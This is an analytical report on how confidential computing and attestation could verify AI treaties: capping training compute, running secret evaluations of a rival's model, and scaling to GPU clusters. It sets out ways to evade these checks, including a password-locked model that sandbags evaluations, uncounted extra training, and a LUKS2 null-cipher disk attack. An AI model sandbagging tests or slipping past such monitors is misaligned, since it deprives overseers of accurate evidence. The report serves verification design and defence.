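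In September 2026, shortly before its sale to Anthropic, **Opaque** released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification. The manifest identifies a model's weights and specifies which software may unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports Opaque's claim that it ran the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

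The public demonstration shows less, because it runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Opaque's Imran Siddique tried two requests for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, and the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. All 91 of the standard's public tests also passed, which confirms that the software makes the intended decisions. But the tests use artificial certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a buyer would have to test the hardware separately.

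Opaque's work also covers the period after a workload receives its key. The manifest requires the workload to renew its authorization at set intervals, or else stop serving and erase the key. A companion standard called TRACE, which Opaque (2026) announced in August with AMD, Intel and others, defines a signed record of which software ran, under which policies, and which tools an AI agent used. Opaque says outsiders can verify these records independently. A Verifier could perhaps build on the format, though records of a training run would need other contents.

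### A training run capped at 10²⁵ operations

Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ operations. The Prover declares a model with 100 billion parameters and plans to train it on 15 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). A common rule allows six operations per parameter per token, roughly two for running the model and four for working out how to adjust it:

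6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

The run would use 90% of the allowance. The rule is an approximation for models that use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out calculations that a cluster performs twice, so the treaty would have to define what counts as an operation. A run of this size would need far more than one server, but a single protected machine is enough to show the logic.

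The two states first approve a training program and compute its hash. The program counts tokens as it runs, and at the end it writes a record containing the parameter count, the token count, and hashes of the settings, the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. It hashes this record together with a nonce from the Verifier, then requests a report from the chip with the resulting hash in the field that software can fill.

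*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists compute, data quantity and parameter count among the claims that verifiable records could support. Ansari also says a TEE might attest to a compute threshold. But an ordinary attestation report contains no operation count. The firms' products could handle the measurement, signature and comparison, but the training program would have to include a token counter.

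If the chip's signing key is safe, such a report would establish that a genuine chip started the approved program and that software in that TEE produced this record. The Prover could not later alter the token count, substitute another dataset or present different weights as the result, because the hashes would no longer match. If the program is also correct and nothing interfered with it, getting from the declared starting weights to the final ones took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

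The Prover could still break the cap by copying out the finished weights and training them on another machine with 3 trillion more tokens. That would add 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the cap. The first report would still be valid and accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a partial check, in which a TEE hashes the weights again at evaluation and deployment and compares them with the weights from training. The extra training would change the hash, but the comparison works only if the Prover deploys the model where the Verifier can check it, and a model for secret military use might never be deployed there.

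The report can also miss code that is loaded after launch. If the approved program runs a script from a data disk, the launch measurement does not include that script, which could train a second model without changing the token counter. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the program might do the same. A fresh report might not reveal this, because AMD's launch measurement does not change while the virtual machine runs. Intel's TDX has extra registers to which software can add measurements after launch, but the software has to record new code before running it, and code that enters through a flaw could skip that step.

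The approved program may also not do what its name implies. A program called "capped trainer" could process every batch of text twice but count it once. If it recorded 15 trillion tokens, the chip would have processed 30 trillion, and the true total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The program's hash would still match the reference value. Siddique similarly warns that an approved program for serving models can export the weights if it has an export function.

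Even an accurate count of operations may not settle whether staying below a given number addresses the danger the treaty's parties were worried about. Baker and colleagues note that somebody still has to show this by a separate analysis.

### Which gaps a setting could close

The products already have settings that deal with much of the late-loading problem. Contrast can restrict a virtual machine to particular containers, storage mounts and environment variables. Restricting environment variables is useful because programs often read their training settings from them. If the approved program has no way to run scripts from a disk, the Prover would need to find a flaw in it to run other code. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists such application vulnerabilities among the risks that Confidential Containers do not cover.

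Who can change those settings matters just as much. According to Edgeless Systems' *The manifest*, a customer can name several owners, but any one of them can install a new manifest alone. If each state held an owner key, the Prover could approve new code without the Verifier's consent. Contrast has an option to disable updates altogether. This would protect the agreement, but every security fix that changed a reference value would then require a new deployment. Fortanix can require a quorum, a set number of people, to approve a key release, and Opaque's manifest needs two signatures. Either approach comes closer to joint control, if the firms let the two states hold the keys.

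Contrast also keeps a linked history of its manifests, each identified by its hash. A Verifier could use this history to trace earlier changes to the approved code, but removing the Coordinator deletes it, as does a command that Edgeless Systems provides. The Verifier should therefore keep its own copy.

Preventing the relay trick requires both a setting and an inspector. By default, Contrast accepts any genuine chip of a supported type, but a customer can supply a list of permitted chip identifiers. Edgeless Systems warns that someone must read each identifier by physically accessing the machine, because a remote query might reach a machine controlled by an attacker. Inspectors could collect the identifiers in the declared data center and add them to the manifest. A server elsewhere could then not answer in place of a listed one unless someone had moved a listed chip or stolen its key. A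 tool that proved a chip's location remotely would reduce the need for visits. Ansari cites researchers who consider the H100's TEE a plausible basis for such a tool, but firms cannot yet configure one.

A key-release policy could also make it harder to continue the training elsewhere. The approved program would encrypt the finished weights before they left the TEE, and the broker would release the key only to approved software that serves the model and has no training or export function. This would bind the Prover only if the Verifier had a say in every release. Opaque's division between builder and custodian could provide that if the custodian were a body that both states trust. The policy would not stop the Prover from training a second copy from scratch in an undeclared building.

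No setting can establish that the token counter is accurate. Both states would have to review the program and test it, preferably by rerunning parts of the declared training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such reruns to link the deployed model to its training. In June 2025 it estimated that the approach was one to four years away and described the technology as very close to ready for production. It left open whether TEEs on existing AI chips can be made secure enough or states would need new chips.

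## Testing one party's model with another party's secret tests

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a company's new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The institute has written a set of questions that it must keep secret, because a company that saw them could train its model to do badly on exactly those questions. The company will not release the model's weights, because the institute could copy them, and so could anyone who broke into the institute. If the institute instead sends its questions through the company's ordinary interface, the company can record them.

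An enclave lets the company and the institute run the tests without showing each other their material. Each encrypts its material and sends it to the same enclave, which runs the model on the tests and releases only a result that both have agreed to. Key release happens twice, once for the model and once for the tests.

Both sides therefore have to approve several things beforehand:

- the program that asks the questions and scores the answers, including every library it uses
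- the hardware and the reference values
- what may leave the enclave, who receives it, and how often the test may run
- what happens to the model and the questions afterwards

The company can read the testing program but not the questions, and the institute cannot read the weights. Each side therefore puts its secrets on a machine that also holds data it has never seen.

### Twenty-eight minutes with GPT-2

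The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined tried this on a small scale in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organizations. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

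Anthropic and the institute each set up a server that held its own material, along with a mock version made of invented data in the same format. A third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, paired an AMD SEV-SNP processor with an H100 GPU and served as the enclave. The evaluation then went as follows:

1. A researcher wrote the testing program in Python, using only the mock versions.
2. The researcher submitted the program with policies on what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
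3. Staff at both organizations reviewed the code and the policies, and signed all the code that the enclave would execute. They could also check the enclave's attestation for themselves.
4. The two servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the program ran.
5. The researcher received the result. The enclave shut down and erased what was left.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues consider this the main finding, because they set out to study how two organizations approve a joint computation and largely assumed the attestation was secure.

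Both numbers would be different in a real case. GPT-2 fits easily on one GPU and five questions are too few for a real evaluation, so the 71 seconds don't indicate how long it would take to test a frontier model. The 27 minutes came from two organizations that wanted the pilot to work and had no secrets at stake. A security agency might take months to decide whether to let a rival's program run on a machine holding its own model.

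The pilot also let the researcher see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Participants said the process showed them too much technical detail, and some wanted something like the padlock a browser shows for a secure website. Trask and colleagues warn that a larger model would have to run on many GPUs, and the timing of traffic between them might leak information about the model.

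OpenMined's PySyft handled the mock data, the approvals and the joint run, while attestation services from NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the chips. Trask and colleagues list no staff or component from Fortanix, Anjuna, Edgeless Systems or Opaque. One of these firms could presumably have done the attestation, since Trask and colleagues say that anyone the parties trust could run that service. The approval process would have been harder to replace, because a supplier would need its own way for one side to write a program against data it cannot see and for the other side to reject that program.

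### A design that also hides the architecture

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a more complete design. It covers inference in general, with a model owner, a data owner who supplies the prompts, and a service provider who runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. The design can encrypt the model's architecture along with its weights, which would fix the pilot's most obvious weakness.

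The program inside the enclave is a generic loader that decrypts and runs whatever model it receives. It contains no secrets, so everybody can read it. One loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change, so two states would seldom have to review it again.

Reading the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. Each party could compile the program separately and compare results, as two rival states would have to. Otherwise, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that specialists compare the compiled program with the source, or that the parties use a program that a third party has compiled and others have checked.

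The model owner must also decide where to keep the decryption key. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient place, but an intruder who took over the owner's administrator account could change one policy there and decrypt the weights. A key server on the owner's own machines avoids this, if the owner can build it securely. The most cautious choice is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's security levels in effect require this for weights that must be protected against attacks by states. It is awkward to engineer because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

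Old software is also a danger. If the owner retires an enclave program because of a flaw but forgets to revoke its access to the key, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation, and break in through the flaw.

The design returns the model's answers to the data owner, as a chatbot's user would expect. In a secret test, the data owner is the testing institute, which could collect a great many answers and use them to train an imitation of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for defenses against reverse-engineering, but an evaluation would also need a program inside the enclave that scores the answers and discards them. They also leave the connections between AI chips out of scope, so the design does not yet cover a model spread over many GPUs.

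### Clean rooms, pooled data and a host that cannot read

Anjuna's Northstar, which grew out of its AI Clean Rooms, is the product whose structure best fits testing one party's model with another party's secret tests. A developer could bring a model, a tester could bring questions, and the shared workload could be the scoring program. But Anjuna sells Northstar for business collaborations, and a tester would still have to supply the scoring, the limits on output and the proof that the developer brought the right model.

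Opaque's product for multi-party analytics grew out of MC2, the Berkeley research project from which the company emerged. It was first meant for organizations that want to analyze their combined data without showing it to one another, usually to get a statistic about everyone's records. In a model evaluation, one party's secret is a model and the other party chooses the questions it answers, which gives the questioner much more opportunity to extract information. Opaque's sale to Anthropic adds a conflict of interest, because an institute testing Anthropic's models is unlikely to want its tests guarded by software Anthropic owns.

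Edgeless Systems runs Privatemode but designed it so that its own staff cannot read customers' prompts. A testing facility would need the same protection from its host, since the company operating it should learn neither the model nor the questions. But in Privatemode, Edgeless Systems provides the model and the customer receives the answers. The service does not support a model owner who wants to hide the weights from everyone else and the answers from the customer.

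A supplier could probably use these products or similar ones to set up a test between two friendly organizations. But such a test also relies on a contract, a court that can enforce it, and usually a cloud company both sides accept, none of which two rival states would have.

### What two rival states would argue about

The Prover and the Verifier would argue first about the testing code. In the pilot, the testing program could import any third-party Python package. That is normal in research, but a suspicious state would have to examine every package for functions that leak data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a minimal image containing only the libraries the program needs. A harder problem, which Harack and colleagues discuss, is that the testing code may itself be secret. The Prover might use the full code to prepare a model that passes without obeying the rule, but it has reason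 to refuse the test if the Verifier hides part of the code. Harack and colleagues expect "a kind of dance", with each side proposing ways to check the other, and say it is unclear where this would end.

Opening the software to inspection and hiding only the test content works well when the test is a list of questions and a simple scoring program. It works less well when the test uses a second AI model to converse with the first, because the tester's model may be just as sensitive and hard to review as the model being tested.

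The location matters because the host state controls who and what enters the site. It can also seize the machine if the agreement collapses, even if the other state guards the building like an embassy. Harack and colleagues note that one state may have more to lose than the other. A Prover submitting a military model to a fairly generic test risks much more than the Verifier, which might therefore accept a machine on the Prover's soil. If the Verifier's tests are sensitive too, the two states again need the neutral data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the sensitivity of the information such a data center might hold with that of the locations of nuclear weapons.

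Network taps would not remove this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design that needs no processor trusted by both states, but the Prover must still send a privacy-preserving facility any data that an auditor challenges.

The states would also have to agree on how much information the test may release. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and, in the worst case, the Verifier has hidden code in the testing program that uses every permitted output to smuggle out information. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, while the model, with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits.

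| What leaves the enclave | The most it could carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits |
| Every answer in full, at 200 tokens each | about 3.4 million bits |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token. Even with full answers, copying the weights bit by bit would take around 470,000 runs, though far fewer might provide enough answers to train an imitation. Stealing the model is infeasible if the tests return only pass or fail. The calculation counts only the official output and assumes that nothing leaks through timing or power use.

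If the result were only "fail", the Prover would want to know which questions its model had failed, to fix the model and to check that the test was fair, but telling the Prover would reveal the tests. The pilot avoided this problem because the organizations had agreed that only the researcher would see the result, whereas a treaty would normally need both states to accept the verdict.

Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors when an automated test is not enough. The assessors would work inside the neutral facility, see only what the Prover had agreed to show them, and send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Microsoft and Huawei offer some precedent, as they already let governments inspect source code in tightly controlled rooms. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider controls ranging from a temporary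 ban on working for any state or major AI company to years of living in an isolated place, though they concede that such isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

### Using a test to spy

Even a one-bit result can reveal sensitive information if the Verifier chooses the test well. In Harack and colleagues' example, the Verifier's secret tests include pictures of a particular camouflage pattern. If the Prover's model fails to recognize it, the Verifier learns of a possible weakness in the Prover's military, even though the enclave has worked perfectly and no weights have leaked. Tests of a model's training code raise a similar problem, because a series of yes-or-no checks for particular techniques could gradually reveal how the Prover trains its models.

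Limits on output do little against this. Ten pass-or-fail tests a day would give the Verifier 3,650 answers in a year, which is tiny compared with the size of the model but still a great deal of intelligence. Stronger cryptography would not solve the problem either. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether AI systems could use such proofs for claims about confidential data. If this worked at scale, the Verifier would no longer have to trust a chip, though Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that it would take an enormous amount of computing. The Verifier would still learn whether the claim was true, which is the secret in the camouflage case.

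So somebody or something has to check the tests, which raises the question of who checks the checker. Harack and colleagues say that a robust answer is beyond the scope of their work, but they offer five partial ones:

- Assessors from neutral states could look at material that neither rival may see.
- The parties could develop public programs that examine private tests for signs of a hidden purpose. A Verifier could design its tests to get past a public program, but this would take extra work.
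- Several states could build private tests and private checks for the same purpose and compare the results. A test that disagreed sharply with the others would attract scrutiny.
- The facility could randomly replace part of a secret test with an openly developed equivalent. If the results changed a lot, the secret part was probably doing something the Verifier had not declared.
- The Verifier could declare what its test is for and commit to its exact content before seeing the checks that the test must pass. It would then risk either being caught or having to refuse a plainly harmless check.

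The neutral assessors seem the most likely to catch the camouflage pictures, since a person with military knowledge might recognize them, but both sides would have strong reason to recruit the assessors. Randomly replacing questions would probably miss a single odd picture among thousands, but it would work better against a test that was mostly a pretext. Committing first prevents the Verifier from tailoring its test to the check, though each check loses much of its value once the other side has seen it.

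The Prover can also refuse a test. Harack and colleagues assume that it always keeps this right, and Anthropic had the same power in the pilot, which required both sides' approval. Refusing protects the Prover's secrets but makes it look guilty, and a dishonest Prover could give the same reasons for refusing as an honest one.

### A model that hides what it can do

The Prover can cheat too, without attacking the enclave. It could train a model that performs poorly unless the prompt contains a particular password. The Verifier's questions would not contain the password, so the model would appear to lack dangerous abilities that the Prover could later unlock. The Prover would deploy the same weights that were tested, so comparing hashes would not reveal the deception.

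Evaluators call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. They can try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model further during the test, but Harack and colleagues warn that a good enough lock might leave no trace for that training to amplify. The enclave would also have to permit the training, and a program that includes it is more complicated to approve than one that only gives the model questions and counts its answers.

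The Verifier could also examine how the Prover made the model. Its program could search the training code and data for the password, or use the Prover's algorithm to train small models on known data and estimate how capable the full model should be. A full model that scored far below the estimate would be suspicious. Both methods require the Prover to bring its training code into the enclave, and Harack and colleagues consider that code perhaps the most sensitive thing it has. They are also unsure whether even skilled people with full access would catch a well-hidden lock. A treaty could instead cap models below the smallest size thought to be dangerous, which would make the secret tests less important and the count of training operations more important.

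## From one protected server to a training cluster

The key releases and secret tests described so far could run on one server, and often on one GPU, but a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations is too large for one server. Whether anyone can attest to such a run depends first on how many GPUs fit inside one protected environment. Published accounts seem to disagree on this number because they describe different hardware generations. NVIDIA describes confidential computing as supported on up to eight GPUs in its newer Blackwell servers. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, but Ansari's evidence comes from an earlier paper and concerns the H100, from the older Hopper generation.

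### One GPU, eight GPUs, a rack

| Hardware | GPUs protected together | Traffic between those GPUs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard confidential mode | 1 | None | NVIDIA's documentation |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted | NVIDIA's documentation |
| Blackwell, HGX B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's documentation, outside tests on the B200 |
| Grace Blackwell racks | Unclear | Unclear | Conflicting statements from suppliers |
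| Vera Rubin racks | 72 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's announcements |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode places the GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic. The reply adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain. That might be enough to reassure a hospital worried about attackers, but a state could probably build the equipment itself.

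Blackwell gained support for multi-GPU confidential computing in stages. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine and described the limit as temporary. The chip was designed to support more, and a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, explains that its NVLink has cryptography hardware that works at close to full speed. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* dates Corvex's production deployment of encrypted GPU-to-GPU traffic to 3 March 2026. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a host to belong to the same virtual machine, so a Verifier would naturally treat the whole server as one unit.

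The next step is to protect a whole rack. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, extends confidential computing across all of them. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, the system was in full production by June 2026. The evidence for its confidential mode is still mostly NVIDIA's description of the design, and a Verifier would want a deployment guide and outside tests before relying on it.

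It is less clear whether the rack-scale version of Blackwell supports confidential computing. It pairs the GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processor, and a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* explains that NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm had finished its confidential-computing standard. Supermicro's *Secure AI* still markets these racks alongside confidential computing, and Super Protocol (2026), another supplier, lists support for them as "expected". A treaty negotiator should assume that confidential computing does not protect these racks until somebody demonstrates that it does.

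### What the protection costs

NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches up to 98% of normal performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on a B300 server with Intel TDX, using 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the server lost between 2.0% and 7.5% of its throughput. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it lost between 1.0% and 3.6%. Only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. The software included two patches written to reduce the loss, and NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, had good reason to tune the test well. Even so, a loss of a few percent would rarely put off a customer.

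*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is the best outside check. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have a stake in the results too, but their method is careful. They ran each job twice on the same Intel server with eight B200s, changing only the confidential-computing settings. Well-tuned inference lost about 1–3% of its performance, but a single GPU running the software as shipped lost 34–39%.

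Most of that larger loss came from waiting. Every instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a model may need around 180 of them to produce its next token. Copying the token back to the processor can also delay the next step. Software that bundles the instructions and copies the tokens in the background recovers nearly all of the lost time.

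Training slows down more, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and NVLink must encrypt them. When Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion parameters, each step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A second model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, slowed by 11%. When they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the slowdown rose to 24%. They think the slowdown in training comes from a hardware limit that software cannot remove.

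In an older study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much larger slowdowns. Training on four protected GPUs took an average of 8.68 times as long as training without protection. For GPT-2-XL, the largest model they tried, it took over 41 times as long, because each training step involved 1,704 encryption and authentication operations. Sending fewer, larger batches of data cut that slowdown to about three times.

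But NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with software running on the GPUs. Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits. The two teams also trained different models and divided the work differently, so the improvement isn't all due to the new chips. For a Blackwell server, 11–24% is the better estimate. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that encryption could slow training more on hardware that has to do it in software.

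### Nine septillion operations on 2,900 GPUs

The capped run needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Asad and Grunseid measured 5.5 × 10¹⁴ on a protected B200 with the 41-billion-parameter model, so this leaves some room for the inefficiencies of a large cluster:

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.25 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or 6.25 million GPU-hours

6.25 million ÷ (90 days × 24 hours) ≈ 2,900 GPUs

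That is about 362 servers with eight GPUs each. If 4 × 10¹⁴ is the speed without protection, a 13% penalty would lengthen the run from 90 days to 102, or require about 409 servers to finish on time. With the 24% penalty, the run would take 112 days. These figures exclude any extra time for communication between servers.

At launch, the Verifier would receive 3,258 reports, one from each of 362 confidential virtual machines and 2,896 GPUs. A computer can easily check the signatures on that many reports, but it is harder to show that the reports describe one training run and that nothing outside them contributed to it.

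Suppose the Prover connects another 41 servers of the same kind and leaves them out of the record. Over the same period they would add about 1.02 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to take the run past the cap of 10²⁵, yet all 3,258 reports would still be genuine. To prevent this, the approved program would have to refuse data from any server without a valid certificate. Edgeless Systems' Coordinator already issues certificates that let approved workloads authenticate one another. This is roughly the right mechanism, but the training traffic would have to use those certificates.

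The token counter also becomes more complicated. If every server holds a complete copy of the model, each processes about 41 billion of the 15 trillion tokens, and the program can add up the counts. If two servers share one copy, both work on the same tokens, and a simple sum would count them twice. The program must therefore record how it has divided the model among the servers, and both states must check that part of the code too.

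A Verifier who wanted both confidentiality and a count of operations from the GPU itself would need NVIDIA to change the design. Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters that track operations, and that engineers could adapt them for governance. But the H100 turns these counters off in confidential mode because they could leak secrets, according to Edgeless Systems' *NVIDIA Hopper H100*.

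### The road between the servers

In a common form of training, each server works on its own share of the text and calculates how the weights should change. The servers then average these changes, called gradients, before starting the next step. The data travel over encrypted NVLink within a Blackwell server and over an ordinary data-center network between servers. Confidential mode removes an important shortcut for the traffic between servers.

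GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid report the same for their newer system. Data must instead go from the GPU to its own server's processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. The training software must also encrypt the data for the network, using keys that exist only inside the attested virtual machines.

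The gradients for 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes, or 25 gigabytes for each of the eight GPUs in a server. With the usual averaging method, each GPU sends about twice its share, or 50 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid measured at best about 10 gigabytes per second between a processor and a protected GPU, compared with about 50 without protection. Sending the gradients would therefore take at least about five seconds instead of about one. For comparison, the computation in a training step of 16 million tokens takes about eight seconds.

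Engineers could hide some of the delay by sending gradients while the GPUs are still computing. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so how much delay would remain is unknown. Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the processors to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

Vera Rubin would reduce the number of borders. The same 2,900 GPUs would fit in 41 racks, and most of the busiest traffic would stay inside each rack, but the racks would still need a network between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. This would stop someone from reading traffic on the cable, but a Verifier would also need to know that the encryption begins and ends inside attested hardware. A forthcoming standard called TDISP should let a confidential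 virtual machine include both the GPU and the network card, which could bring the shortcut back. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet shipping on their system.

### Ninety days of breakdowns

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. That suits a server that answers chatbot users, but a training cluster will lose machines during a run. Suppose, for illustration, that each server fails once every three years. A cluster of 362 servers would then have about 30 failures in 90 days.

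If the fault is in one GPU, a technician replaces it and restarts the server. Because all eight GPUs belong to one virtual machine, the whole server has to attest again. If the states have agreed on a list of permitted chips, an inspector must also read the new chip's identifier and add it to the list. Meanwhile, the other 361 servers either wait or continue with a smaller group, and the record has to show which.

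The cluster then goes back to its last saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If it saves one every hour, a failure wastes half an hour of work on average, and 30 failures waste about 15 hours, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations. This is less than 1% of the run. The treaty must specify whether wasted work counts toward the cap. Counting it would be safer, since a dishonest Prover could otherwise report a fake crash and secretly keep the weights it claimed to have lost.

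Repairs also give the Prover an excuse for gaps. A server it reports as broken might be training something else for a week. The Verifier could compare the failure rate with that of similar clusters, watch the repair area, or require broken machines to stay disconnected. These are ordinary measures, but they need inspectors because attestation software can't carry them out alone.

Some restarts would be deliberate. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, operators using Hopper's eight-GPU mode cannot replace the encryption keys without restarting the virtual machine. Each key works with a limited supply of one-time numbers, and when these run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode disables the tools engineers normally use to see how a GPU spends its time. This would make it harder to find a slow chip that is holding up thousands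 of others.

### How far the four firms have gone

The deployments the four firms describe are much smaller than this, or of a different kind. Edgeless Systems' Privatemode is an inference service that handles each customer's prompts independently, so the company can add servers without synchronizing them. The company also protects 50 million patient records, but that figure is a poor basis for estimating its GPU use. Fortanix names the hardware in its partnerships with HPE and L&T Vyoma but doesn't say how many machines are in use.

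The technology Opaque bought in May 2026 brought it closest to training, but the GPU test it has claimed was a key release on an H100. Anjuna's documentation also mostly covers what happens at launch.

Key management is the part most likely to scale, because a system built to serve large companies can easily handle key requests from a few hundred servers at startup and a few dozen more requests after failures. A supplier that does this well might still be unable to keep 362 servers training together for three months with a complete record.

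Contrast supports confidential GPUs only on servers with AMD processors, while NVIDIA's benchmark, Asad and Grunseid's tests and the Corvex deployment all used Intel TDX. Edgeless Systems would have to extend Contrast before it could support confidential GPUs on the machines with the best published results.

### Chips the software cannot question

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Older GPUs lack the feature, so the startups' software has nothing to query on them. If each performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 1,300 older GPUs could still supply the missing 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The states could retire these GPUs, keep them under inspection, or monitor them with the network devices that Harack and colleagues propose.

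Replacing older chips with newer ones would take time. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread enough. Confidential mode already ships, but it too spreads only as fast as owners replace their hardware.

Confidential computing could be used on some Chinese clusters. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list the H20 and H800, two Hopper chips made for the Chinese market, as supporting the single-GPU mode. The American root of trust would still be a political problem for Beijing, and the single-GPU limit would prevent attestation of a large training run.

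Huawei's accelerators would need separate support, because the GPU checks in the four firms' products are built around NVIDIA's reports and services. A supplier would have to obtain Huawei's reference values, develop a way to check its signatures, and link the accelerators' reports to those of the host processor. This would require new engineering and Huawei's cooperation. The test of TLSLatch on a Hygon processor shows that attested virtual machines can run on Chinese processors. If a cluster paired such a processor with an accelerator that lacked attestation, the Verifier could identify the program that sent work to the accelerator but would have no signed evidence from the accelerator itself.

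## Software flaws, certificates and who can inspect the code

Attestation can show that approved software is running, but that software may have flaws that the machine's operator can exploit. In October 2025 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a weakness shared by eight confidential-computing systems, including products from Fortanix and Edgeless Systems. According to Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), anyone able to write to a protected machine's disk could read all the confidential data stored there and change it at will.

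### A disk that only appeared to be encrypted

Suppose the hospital's AI application saves summaries of patient records. The TEE protects them in memory, but the disk is outside the TEE, so the confidential virtual machine has to encrypt the files itself. All eight systems used LUKS2, a common Linux format for encrypted disks. A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that specifies the cipher and contains an encrypted copy of the disk's key. The header can specify a "null" cipher, which leaves data unchanged.

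The systems did not check the header properly, so a dishonest administrator could proceed as follows:

1. The administrator gives the virtual machine a disk whose header selects the null cipher.
2. The virtual machine tries to unlock the disk with its secret passphrase. Any passphrase works with a null cipher, so the disk opens without an error.
3. The application saves the summaries, and the administrator reads them.

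The chip and the software would both be genuine, so the attestation report would still pass. Trail of Bits notes that engineers designed LUKS2 for disks in ordinary PCs and servers, and that few Linux tools protect a virtual machine from a hostile host. The maintainers of cryptsetup, the program that opens these disks, replied that LUKS was never meant to guarantee integrity in this setting and that older systems need the null cipher. They fixed part of the problem in version 2.8.1, but an attacker could still take a header that the virtual machine had made for another disk and change only the cipher used for the data, leaving the protected key intact.

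In the capped training run, the Prover would gain little by reading the disk, because it already knows its own weights, but it could gain a lot by changing what is stored there. When the cluster reloads its last checkpoint after a breakdown, the Prover could substitute weights it had trained further on other machines, and the token count would not include the extra training. To prevent this, the approved program could send the Verifier a hash of every checkpoint and load only a checkpoint that matched. In a neutral data center, where the disk might hold both states' secrets, reading the disk would be as serious as changing it.

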